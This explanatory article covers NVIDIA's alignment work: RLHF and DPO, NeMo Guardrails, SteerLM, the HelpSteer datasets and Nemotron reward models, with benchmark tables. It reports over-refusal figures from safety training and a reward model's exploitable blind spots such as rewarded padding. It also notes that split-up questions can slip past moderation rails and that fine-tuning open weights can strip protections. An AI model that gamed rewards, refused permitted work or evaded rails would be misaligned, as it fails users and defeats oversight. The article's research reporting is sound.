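# NVIDIA's open alignment work: SteerLM, the HelpSteer datasets, the Nemotron reward models and NeMo-Aligner

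## Background: training a model on human judgments and guarding it from outside

NVIDIA, the American maker of AI chips, has published open work on alignment since 2023. Alignment is the further training that makes a language model follow instructions and answer in ways people judge helpful and safe. The work has four parts: SteerLM, a method for steering a model by rated attributes such as helpfulness; HelpSteer and its successors, datasets of human ratings; the Nemotron reward models, which score other models' answers; and NeMo-Aligner, software for running the training on hundreds of GPUs, which NVIDIA has since replaced with NeMo RL. Anyone can download the data, models and code. NVIDIA also publishes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that controls a model from outside without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

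### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is first pretrained on a vast amount of unlabelled text, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If someone types in a question about resetting a router, it may produce three more questions instead of an answer, because it has learned to produce plausible continuations, and on a help page one question often follows another.

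Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down with examples. People, or another language model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those responses. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 90% adds 0.11. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, treat SFT as a prerequisite for what follows, since a base model without it is very unlikely to respond as instructed. They also note that projects that relied on SFT alone did less well than projects that also used feedback on better and worse responses. This is not very surprising, because SFT never shows the model a worse response to avoid.

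Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons of model outputs. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2017 so that researchers would not have to write a reward function by hand. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave the usual recipe for language models, which starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The second stage produces a reward model, a model that scores a response. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then take the SFT model, put a new output layer on top that gives a single number $r$, and train it so that the chosen response gets the higher number. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first one wins:

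$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and if they were equal, it would be 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.31. A Bradley-Terry reward model can therefore rank two responses to a prompt, but its score for a single response has no fixed meaning, unlike a rating of "4 out of 4 for correctness".

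The third stage trains the SFT model using the reward model. The SFT model generates responses to a batch of prompts (a step called the rollout), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the SFT model's weights so that responses with better scores than expected become more probable. PPO also limits how far one update can shift those probabilities. A separate model, the critic, estimates the expected reward in advance. Training therefore involves running four large models together: the model being trained, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the SFT model. Shen and colleagues name this as a main reason why few organisations without ample resources adopted RLHF.

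The frozen copy is there for the KL penalty, a cost that keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of its starting point. What PPO maximises is roughly

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y for prompt x, and β sets the price of drifting. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model costs 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an approximation of the people whose choices it learned from. If those people leaned slightly towards long answers, say, the reward model may overrate length, and a model that trains hard enough against it will learn to pad. Shen and colleagues call such weaknesses "blind spots", and the further the model moves from its starting point, the more of them it can find and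 exploit.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains a model on the same chosen and rejected pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward with β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, and feeds the difference between the two responses into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training thus makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. DPO is far simpler to run than PPO because it has no critic and the model generates nothing during training. However, it learns only from responses already in the dataset, while PPO gets a score for whatever the model currently produces. DPO also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. Where that model is not available, Shen and colleagues suggest approximating it with SFT on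 the preferred responses.

GRPO, now a popular alternative to PPO, drops the critic and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, ran more than 1,200 training runs and found that PPO generally did better at small batch sizes, while GRPO caught up as batches grew. Human preference is also no longer the only source of reward. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods in current use: SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code.

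### Guardrails around the model

Guardrails are software around a deployed model that checks or redirects its inputs and outputs, whereas the methods described so far change the model's weights. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe NVIDIA's toolkit as a proxy between the user and the model, and they contrast programmable rails with those embedded in the model by alignment training. Users cannot easily change embedded rails at run time, and each new one may need a large set of human ratings. Programmable rails are readable rules that a developer writes, partly in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python, and they work with different models. As NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* explains, a developer turns them on or off in a configuration file, so changing a policy requires no retraining.

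A hypothetical example shows what each of the two layers does. A bank runs a support assistant on an open model and gives it access to a staff handbook and an account-lookup tool. A user says they are writing a crime novel and asks how a character could empty her late mother's account without the bank noticing.

Without rails, the model's response depends entirely on its training. If the raters saw dangerous requests and preferred refusals, the model will probably refuse, or write a scene with no usable detail. But training only shifted probabilities over the examples it had, so a request disguised in a way unlike any of them may get through. General training also doesn't teach the model the bank's own rules, such as sending questions about a dead customer's account to the bereavement team.

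With rails, the message passes through up to five kinds of check. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes them, and its *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows their order. Input rails run first, before the message reaches the model. They check for harmful content, forbidden topics and attempts to get around the model's safety training (jailbreaks), and they can mask personal data. In the 2023 version, a language model read the user's message and answered yes or no to whether the message would make a model break moderation policies. The novel may get past this second model too.

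If the message gets through, dialogue rails handle it next. A language model reduces it to a short standard phrase, such as "ask about deceased customer's account". If the developers wrote a flow for that phrase, the flow fixes the next step. Here, the user gets the bereavement team's number, even if the novel's plot calls for something else. If there is no flow, the language model picks the next step itself, and the bank again relies on training. Retrieval rails filter the handbook passages the system retrieves for the answer, and could drop one about fraud controls. Execution rails check the arguments and results of tool calls, and block an account lookup for anyone other than the logged-in customer. Output rails check the draft answer last. They can block or edit it, compare its facts with the source, or remove sensitive data.

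A determined user can still get round the input and output checks. The 2023 moderation prompts contained one message or one response without the surrounding conversation, so someone who splits a question into several innocent-looking parts might pass every check. In that case, a trained model that receives the whole conversation as input is the better defence.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation rails on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half ordinary requests. OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 blocked only 24% of the harmful prompts by itself. Adding an input rail raised that to 87%, and using both input and output rails raised it to 97%, but also blocked 5% of the ordinary requests. The better-aligned gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts by itself and about 99% with rails, which also blocked 2% of the ordinary requests. The rails helped the less-aligned model more.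 However, the gain for gpt-3.5-turbo amounts to only about six prompts, too few to support a strong conclusion, and both models are long out of date. Managing the dialogue also required three chained calls to the language model, which made a response take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call.

Even so, Rebedea and colleagues advised against using the toolkit alone, especially for safety, and recommended combining it with embedded rails. NVIDIA later gave the same advice. In an undated post on a "safety recipe" for AI agents, it reported that safety training raised an open model's content-safety score from 88% to 94%, and its score for resisting attacks from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The model was still clearly vulnerable to attacks, and NVIDIA recommended guardrails at run time for the remaining risk.

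### Who controls which layer

Training sets a model's default behaviour wherever its weights run, while rails apply only in a deployment that includes them. This hardly matters for a closed model, because the company that trained it also runs it and can keep the rails in place. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them without rails.

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on this problem. Scovetta (2026) introduced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies warn that operators may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise run, and that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its trained-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.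 Trained-in protections therefore move with a model more easily than outside controls do, but someone with the weights can undo them.

A recent attempt to strengthen the model layer comes from Scale AI, a data and training company that also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), published on 1 December, covers four risk areas from the joint guidance and two of NVIDIA's open models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. The motivating case is an analyst on a network with no outside connection, who asks for a summary of public reports on a chemical plant accident and then, under the guise of a training exercise, for a way to cause one. No provider's filter stands between this user and the model. (The operator could still install rails of its own.)

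A model can score perfectly on safety by refusing everything, so Scale AI paired requests a model should refuse with similar legitimate ones it should answer. In the results below, "thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning: risk score on dangerous prompts, thinking on (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |
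| Lightning: the same, thinking off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Lightning: over-refusal of harmless look-alikes, thinking on | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Bolt: refusals of requests to profile people | 8% | 59% |
| Bolt: completion of the lawful versions | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Bolt: resistance to planted instructions that waste tokens | 47% | 93% |

The first three rows come from FORTRESS, Scale AI's benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. SFT alone lowered Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 and added no refusals. The later stages, which included DPO, lowered the score further but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from about one in twelve to one in eight.

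The profiling result looks cleaner. Scale AI wrote 260 requests to score or sort people by traits such as religion or national origin, each paired with a lawful version that left out the profiling, and trained Bolt by reinforcement learning with NVIDIA's NeMo RL. Bolt declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas absent from the training data, so it had learned something broader than the training cases. The run took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. The training had small side effects, including slightly more refusals of harmless requests on a separate benchmark.

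For the fourth area, overreliance, Scale AI compared Lightning with thinking on and off, rather than a model before and after training. Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with it off.

Scale AI has an interest in these results because it sells this kind of training (*Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready*, 2026), and it built both FORTRESS and the profiling test. However, the paired design rules out the easiest way to get a good score, and the company published the rise in over-refusal along with the gains. Bolt still failed to decline about two in five profiling requests on the first try, so a lender or employer that wants to stop those too will need a rail.

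## 2023: SteerLM and the first HelpSteer dataset

SteerLM, which NVIDIA published in October 2023, was an attempt to make a model's trained behaviour adjustable. A developer can change a guardrail in a configuration file, but changing what a model learned from RLHF takes another training run. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that RLHF is hard to run and reduces human preference to one number. That number reflects whatever mixture of helpfulness, humour and politeness the raters happened to reward. Users cannot ask for a different mixture, so a game studio that wants a rude villain gets the same polite assistant as a bank.

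SteerLM drops reinforcement learning and puts the ratings into the model's input instead.

### The four steps

The method starts with a model that rates responses. Dong and colleagues took Open Assistant, a dataset of 48,800 conversations with human ratings, and picked seven of its 13 attributes. They left out others, such as hate speech, because they would always want those at zero. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the seven numbers out as text:

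`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

The attribute prediction model is a language model that learns to produce this string from a prompt and a response. For prompt x, response y and attribute string v, its loss is

$$L_{APM} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss, except that the target is the string of ratings.

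Next, the attribute prediction model labels the training data, choosing the most probable token at each point in the string. It can label conversations that have no attribute ratings, including the 348,600 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which records only which of two responses people preferred. It also relabels Open Assistant, the dataset it learned from, because human ratings are noisy. Some annotators misread the instructions, and some give full marks more readily than others. Training one model on all their ratings evens out some of this noise.

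The third step is attribute-conditioned SFT, which trains the model that people will actually use:

$$L_{ACSFT} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

The string of ratings is now part of the input, and the response is the target. Suppose the dataset contains a curt, wrong answer to a question about descaling a kettle, with a quality rating of 2. Plain SFT makes that answer more probable, whereas attribute-conditioned SFT makes it more probable after `quality:2` and uses better answers to teach the model what should follow `quality:9`. The model can therefore learn from bad responses, as in RLHF, while still training on a fixed dataset.

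The last step, bootstrapping, imitates the part of RLHF in which a model learns from its own output. Dong and colleagues listed every attribute combination in the training data with quality at 9, drew combinations from the list at random, and had the model generate several responses to each training prompt with those attributes. The attribute prediction model then rated the responses, and a second round of attribute-conditioned SFT used them with their predicted ratings, so a response generated at `quality:9` but rated 6 was labeled `quality:6`.

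### Changing the string

Whoever runs the model writes the string. In most of their tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0, as in the string above. They also changed one number at a time. With humour between 0 and 3, the model responded to "What's a good way to spend a day?" with a long list of activities. At 6, it added a reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed at a reasonable hour. At 9, it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" When asked "Tell me a joke", the model told one only at 9, and at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

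Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity setting more systematically. They gave the model the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and scored its responses with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The average score rose from 0.063 at setting 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. Toxicity rose with each increase in the setting, as intended, but not by much, and more than half of the rise came between 0 and 3.

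SteerLM lets users raise a model's toxicity as well as lower it. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users might exploit this, although they saw legitimate uses in games and in testing other systems. They said an operator can let users control only some of the attributes unless those users have an acceptable reason to control more. They also preferred giving developers explicit control over a model's values to imposing values that nobody can adjust. Restricting access works if a company runs the model and writes the attribute string itself. But NVIDIA also released a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM model for download, and anyone who runs it can raise its toxicity by putting `toxicity:9` in the string.

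Another objection is that some settings conflict. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with high helpfulness and very low verbosity. If no response to that prompt could earn both ratings, SteerLM's output may be uncontrolled. Later measurements on a different model, a small Llama, make this worry more plausible. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions that correspond to different tones in the model's internal activations, and found that "concise" and "expert" pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.45. NVIDIA later conceded in *HelpSteer2* (2024) that the original training does not explicitly make responses match the requested ratings, a gap that SteerLM 2.0 was meant to close.

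### The October 2023 tests

Dong and colleagues trained two SteerLM models, one from a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model and the other from Llama 2 13B. They tested both on the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 single-turn prompts ranging from general knowledge to code. GPT-4 scored each response and ChatGPT 3.5's response to the same prompt from 1 to 10, judging every pair in both orders because order affects such scores. The larger SteerLM model's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's, and the smaller one's was 102.6%. Guanaco 65B, an open SFT model, reached 102.4%, and an open 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF reached 94.2%.

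Twelve volunteers with a university education and a coding background then ranked responses from SteerLM 43B, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco without knowing which model wrote each one. Dong and colleagues turned the rankings into Elo ratings. SteerLM scored 1040, ChatGPT 981 and Guanaco 977, which implies that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT 59% of the time. However, the 95% confidence intervals, 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT, overlap for about two thirds of their length, so this is fairly weak evidence that people preferred SteerLM.

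Length is also a problem, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and SteerLM's responses averaged 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193. Dong and colleagues thought this bias was slight, because SteerLM led its closest competitor by 74 Elo points with GPT-4 as the judge and still led by 59 with human volunteers. But the closest competitor was Guanaco in GPT-4's comparisons and ChatGPT in the volunteers'. SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT fell from 116 points with GPT-4 to 59 with the volunteers. GPT-4's bias towards length may explain a good part of that drop, and the volunteers may have favoured longer answers too.

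Dong and colleagues' ablation, which added the components one at a time, is more informative about the method. Plain SFT on all of Open Assistant gave 79.7% of ChatGPT's score. Adding the human ratings to the input raised this to 96.2%, a gain equal to two thirds of the total improvement. Further fine-tuning on 3,400 top-rated responses raised the score to 98.1%, and replacing the human ratings with predicted ones raised it to 102.7%. HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity added one more point, and bootstrapping added the last half point, bringing the score to 104.2%.

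The attribute labels clearly accounted for most of the improvement, but the weak baseline makes their benefit look larger. The 79.7% model was trained to imitate every response in the dataset, including the bad ones. Removing the bad responses also avoids this problem. Guanaco was trained on a filtered version of the same dataset and reached 102.4%, although it is a larger model.

### HelpSteer: ratings collected for the purpose

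Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, found that some responses in the Open Assistant data were wrong, incoherent or too wordy. They also found that SteerLM did less well on tasks that start from a given text, such as summarising and extraction, and suspected that Open Assistant's volunteers had found the long prompts for these tasks unappealing. The ratings for creativity and humour were also of limited use, since neither has much to do with the quality of a response to tasks such as classification.

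In November 2023 NVIDIA released its own dataset, HelpSteer. It started with 10,459 prompts, about half written by Scale AI and the rest generated from templates. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model produced four responses to each prompt, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated them. Every annotator first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. After filtering, 37,120 of the 41,836 responses remained. NVIDIA did not use GPT-4 as a rater, partly because little was known about its biases and partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models.

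The annotators gave each response five ratings from 0 to 4:

- helpfulness: how useful the response is overall
- correctness: whether it is free of errors and covers everything the prompt requires
- coherence: whether it is clear and consistent
- complexity: from language a child could follow to an expert's
- verbosity: how wordy it is for what the prompt calls for

In one example from the guidelines, the task is to summarize a paragraph about blue light from screens in two sentences. A response that copies the paragraph's first sentence gets 4 for coherence but 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. A proper summary gets 4 for all three. A pairwise comparison would have recorded only that the summary was better.

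Rating each response by itself also scales better. Twice as many responses mean twice the work, whereas the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. (The real saving is smaller, because people who rank responses don't have to compare every pair.)

Correctness had the strongest correlation with helpfulness, at 0.85, compared with 0.63 for coherence, 0.26 for verbosity and 0.24 for complexity. Wang and colleagues reported that the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. But squaring the correlation for correctness gives 72.7%, so the other three add almost nothing to a linear prediction. The correlation may be so high partly because the definitions overlap, since a response that leaves out something the prompt required is both less correct and less helpful.

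### What changed in the method, and the results

Wang and colleagues also simplified SteerLM. They dropped bootstrapping because it gained so little, and by 2024 Shen and colleagues were describing SteerLM as a three-step method. The original attribute prediction model wrote out its ratings as a string, and Wang and colleagues replaced it with a regression model. The new model takes the last hidden state of a Llama 2 13B model (the list of numbers from which it would normally predict the next token) and passes it through a separate output layer for each attribute, which gives a number directly. They reported that this worked better but didn't say why. One likely reason is that a language model's loss treats the digits as unrelated tokens, so if the true rating is 4, predicting 0 is penalized no more than predicting 3 with the same confidence. A regression loss grows as the prediction gets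 further from the true rating.

The regression model learned to rate responses on nine attributes, five from HelpSteer and four from Open Assistant. It then labelled Open Assistant's conversations, and the final 70-billion-parameter model was trained only on those, not on HelpSteer's responses.

Wang and colleagues compared the result with other models built on Llama 2 70B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

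| Method | Preference or rating data | MT-Bench | Mean length (characters) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | HelpSteer and Open Assistant | 7.54 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
| RLHF | HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 832 | 7,168 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 835 | 1,024 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 788 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (RLHF) | Meta's private data | 6.86 | 1,351 | not published |
| SFT | none | 6.29 | 604 | 1,024 |

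At the time, 7.54 was the highest score for an open model trained without data from more powerful models. Twelve volunteers preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model in 62.9% of comparisons and to Llama 2 Chat in 57.5%. SteerLM's responses were again longer than those of most rivals, though Llama 2 Chat's were even longer and it scored lower.

The RLHF model learned from different data, so the table does not show that SteerLM is a better method. Another of the paper's results suggests that the data mattered more than the method. SteerLM scored 7.36 with only the HelpSteer attributes in its input, but 6.90 with only the Open Assistant attributes, slightly below DPO on Open Assistant and well below RLHF. SteerLM also needed about a fifth of the GPU-hours of RLHF, a saving that is easier to credit to the method.

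Wang and colleagues then removed one HelpSteer attribute at a time. Removing correctness lowered the MT-Bench score the most, to 6.92, while the other four removals gave scores from 7.07 to 7.17. Without correctness, the model also wrote at a higher reading level, so its answers sounded more sophisticated but were less helpful. Removing helpfulness slightly raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues took this to suggest that training for helpfulness alone can hold back accuracy.

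The attributes are less distinct than their names suggest, however. Removing verbosity lowered the TruthfulQA score more (to 0.522) than removing correctness did (to 0.547). The attributes also differed in how much their settings changed the responses. Increasing verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but increasing complexity raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades.

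### Tests by other researchers

SteerLM did badly in the first of two outside comparisons. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback in words works better than feedback in numbers. GPT-3.5 sorted a small model's responses into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". One copy of the model trained with these labels in its input, and a SteerLM version trained with equivalent strings such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`. Both went through 20 rounds of generating responses and training on them.

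With phrases, the number of harmless and very helpful responses rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by half. The SteerLM version also became less harmful, but mostly by becoming less helpful, as it refused to answer questions or gave irrelevant answers. It differed so much from its starting model that its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, became very large. Asked about a prank with a sister's shampoo bottle, it repeatedly stated that the sister "is not actually a person who is living in the world".

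Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not follow NVIDIA's recipe, though. They had no attribute prediction model trained on human ratings, and they replaced one large training run on existing conversations with many small rounds on the model's own output. Neither version had a KL penalty. Their model had only 2.8 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's largest had 43 and 70 billion. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the risks of running numerical conditioning in a loop than about SteerLM as NVIDIA used it.

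Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more favorable test in *Steerable by Design*. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate control channel from the start of pretraining, which ordinary text cannot overwrite. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on about 350,000 conversations written around particular themes. In the SteerLM-style version, the prompt listed up to four attributes with levels from 0 to 10. In another version, it contained a written instruction. A language model rated how clearly each theme came through, from 0 to 2, and how fluent the responses were. They also used an automated search to find sentences that would cancel the steering when added to the user's message.

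| Model and method | Theme score | Fluency | Theme score kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt, no steering training | 0.45 | 1.22 | 76% |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style fine-tuning | 1.13 | 1.06 | 73% |
| Pythia, fine-tuning with written instructions | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% |
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% |

SteerLM-style training thus made the model far easier to steer than prompting alone. Mancelle scored higher when its settings were calculated from examples of each theme. When Castillo and colleagues instead chose them from a one-sentence description, much as they did for the SteerLM-style model, Mancelle scored 1.10, about the same as that model. Mancelle's clearer advantage was resistance to attack. An attribute string is part of the same text as the user's message, so other text can counteract it.

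Written instructions did better than numbers in this experiment too, but the comparison favoured them because they had the same form in training and in the test. The attributes were topics extracted automatically from another model, with levels based on how closely they matched the theme. Nobody had rated responses for these attributes, so the experiment tested SteerLM's format and not the value of human ratings.

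Other recent methods leave the model's weights alone. Ghasemi and colleagues steer several attributes at once by editing activations while the model runs, and used HelpSteer as a supplementary test. *DIAL* (2026) keeps SteerLM's numerical dial but needs no rated responses. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without an instruction such as "Keep it short", and defines a level α by

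$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{base}^{\,1-\alpha}\,\pi_{prompted}^{\,\alpha}$$

At α = 1 the model follows the instruction as usual, at 0.5 the instruction has half its normal influence, and at 2 it has double. A small add-on network learns to reproduce these levels with almost no loss of speed. The method therefore works for instructions that nobody has collected ratings for, but α is relative to the model's usual behavior, whereas a SteerLM helpfulness rating of 9 refers to what human raters found helpful.

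## 2024 to 2026: HelpSteer2, its successors and the Nemotron reward models

SteerLM's attribute prediction model can also serve as a reward model, because its ratings can be used to rank any two responses to a prompt. The first HelpSteer was poor training data for reward models. When NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 3 70B on it, the model scored 66.1% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. In June 2024 NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, and the same base model trained on it scored 88.8%.

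*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the test, which has 2,985 prompts in four categories. The Chat category pairs a good response with a bad one, Chat-Hard a very good response with a merely good one, Safety a refusal with compliance, and Reasoning a correct solution to a maths or coding problem with an incorrect one. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

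More than 95% of HelpSteer2's 10,681 prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA kept only the users' messages, to avoid licensing restrictions on ChatGPT's answers. It dropped prompts with code or in languages other than English because it could not expect its annotators to judge them. It then sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, with extra weight on the most complex prompts.

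Each prompt in HelpSteer2 has two responses from different sources, whereas the first HelpSteer had four from a single model. Most of the HelpSteer2 responses came from three generations of NVIDIA's own models, and people wrote 5.9% of them.

About 1,000 annotators, hired through Scale AI, rated the responses on the same five attributes as before, from 0 to 4. HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per response, up from one in the first HelpSteer, and added two more if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Annotators also rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to keep the scores consistent. NVIDIA and Scale AI kept the three annotations that agreed best for each response, dropped prompts where even those three differed by more than 2 points, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. In all, they discarded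 about half of the annotations.

*HelpSteer2* measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often two annotators gave the same response ratings of i and j, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if their ratings were paired at random. A disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and stricter quality control, and to 0.791 after the last filter. This means the average squared disagreement fell from 54% of the chance level to 21%.

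Part of this rise comes from the method, since keeping the three closest annotations raises kappa even if nobody judges any better. The annotators also chose between the two responses to each prompt, and similar filtering alone raised kappa for those choices from 0.489 to 0.843. The final figure is therefore a poor measure of how much people agree about helpfulness. The filtering also means that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 learns from few cases where careful people disagree.

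### What the new data bought

| Base model | Training data | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 92.0 | 87.1 |

HH-RLHF has more than ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, so size clearly wasn't what mattered. It is harder to say what did, because HelpSteer2 had different prompts, stronger and more varied responses, and more careful annotation, and no experiment changed these one at a time.

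The last row is Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which led the RewardBench leaderboard on 12 June 2024. The best closed model, from Cohere, scored 89.5%. ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.8%, but its training data included output from GPT-4, which NVIDIA avoided for legal reasons. On the leaderboard's optional fifth category, a group of older test sets, NVIDIA's model scored 67.4%, well below Cohere's 78.2%. *HelpSteer2* leaves this category out of the headline score and suggests that rivals had trained on data from the same sets.

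### The case for predicting ratings

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is a regression reward model, like the one NVIDIA trained on the first HelpSteer. It predicts the five HelpSteer ratings, and a weighted sum of them gives a single reward (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). For the Llama version, NVIDIA used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. NVIDIA chose these weights because they best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench's own prompts, so RewardBench is not an independent test of the formula.

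One of NVIDIA's two arguments for regression concerned the risk that a reward model rates long responses too highly. A model that has to predict verbosity separately can, in principle, distinguish length from helpfulness.

The second concerns comparisons between prompts. Any prompt-specific offset f(x) leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

A Bradley-Terry model could add 100 to the score of every response about tax law and nothing to responses about cooking without changing its training loss, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 2 on another. Regression scores have a fixed meaning, with 4 for perfectly helpful and 0 for not helpful, so a developer can discard every training example below 3. The advantage is smaller for reinforcement learning, because algorithms such as GRPO compare responses to the same prompt and the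 offset cancels out.

### Ratings against preferences on the same data

Neither argument shows that regression gives a more accurate reward model. Nobody had tested this fairly, because no public dataset had both ratings and purpose-made preferences for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2024) filled this gap by releasing the choices that HelpSteer2's annotators had made alongside their ratings. Annotators had to choose the better response, mark it as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and explain why. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

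The preferences added information to the ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on these pairs. With Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m for the strength of the preference, the losses are:

$$L_{regular} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \quad L_{margin} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \quad L_{scaled} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

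Suppose annotators found one response much better than the other (m = 3) and the model scores it 1 point higher. The regular loss is 0.31, the same as for a slight preference. The margin loss is 2.13, because the model's gap is 2 points short of the 3 points the label calls for. The scaled loss is 0.94, three times the regular loss, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. If the gap grows to 4, the margin loss is still 0.31, while the scaled loss falls to 0.05. The margin loss forces the scores to spread out in proportion to the labels, while the scaled loss only gives clear preferences more weight.

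All the models in the next table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
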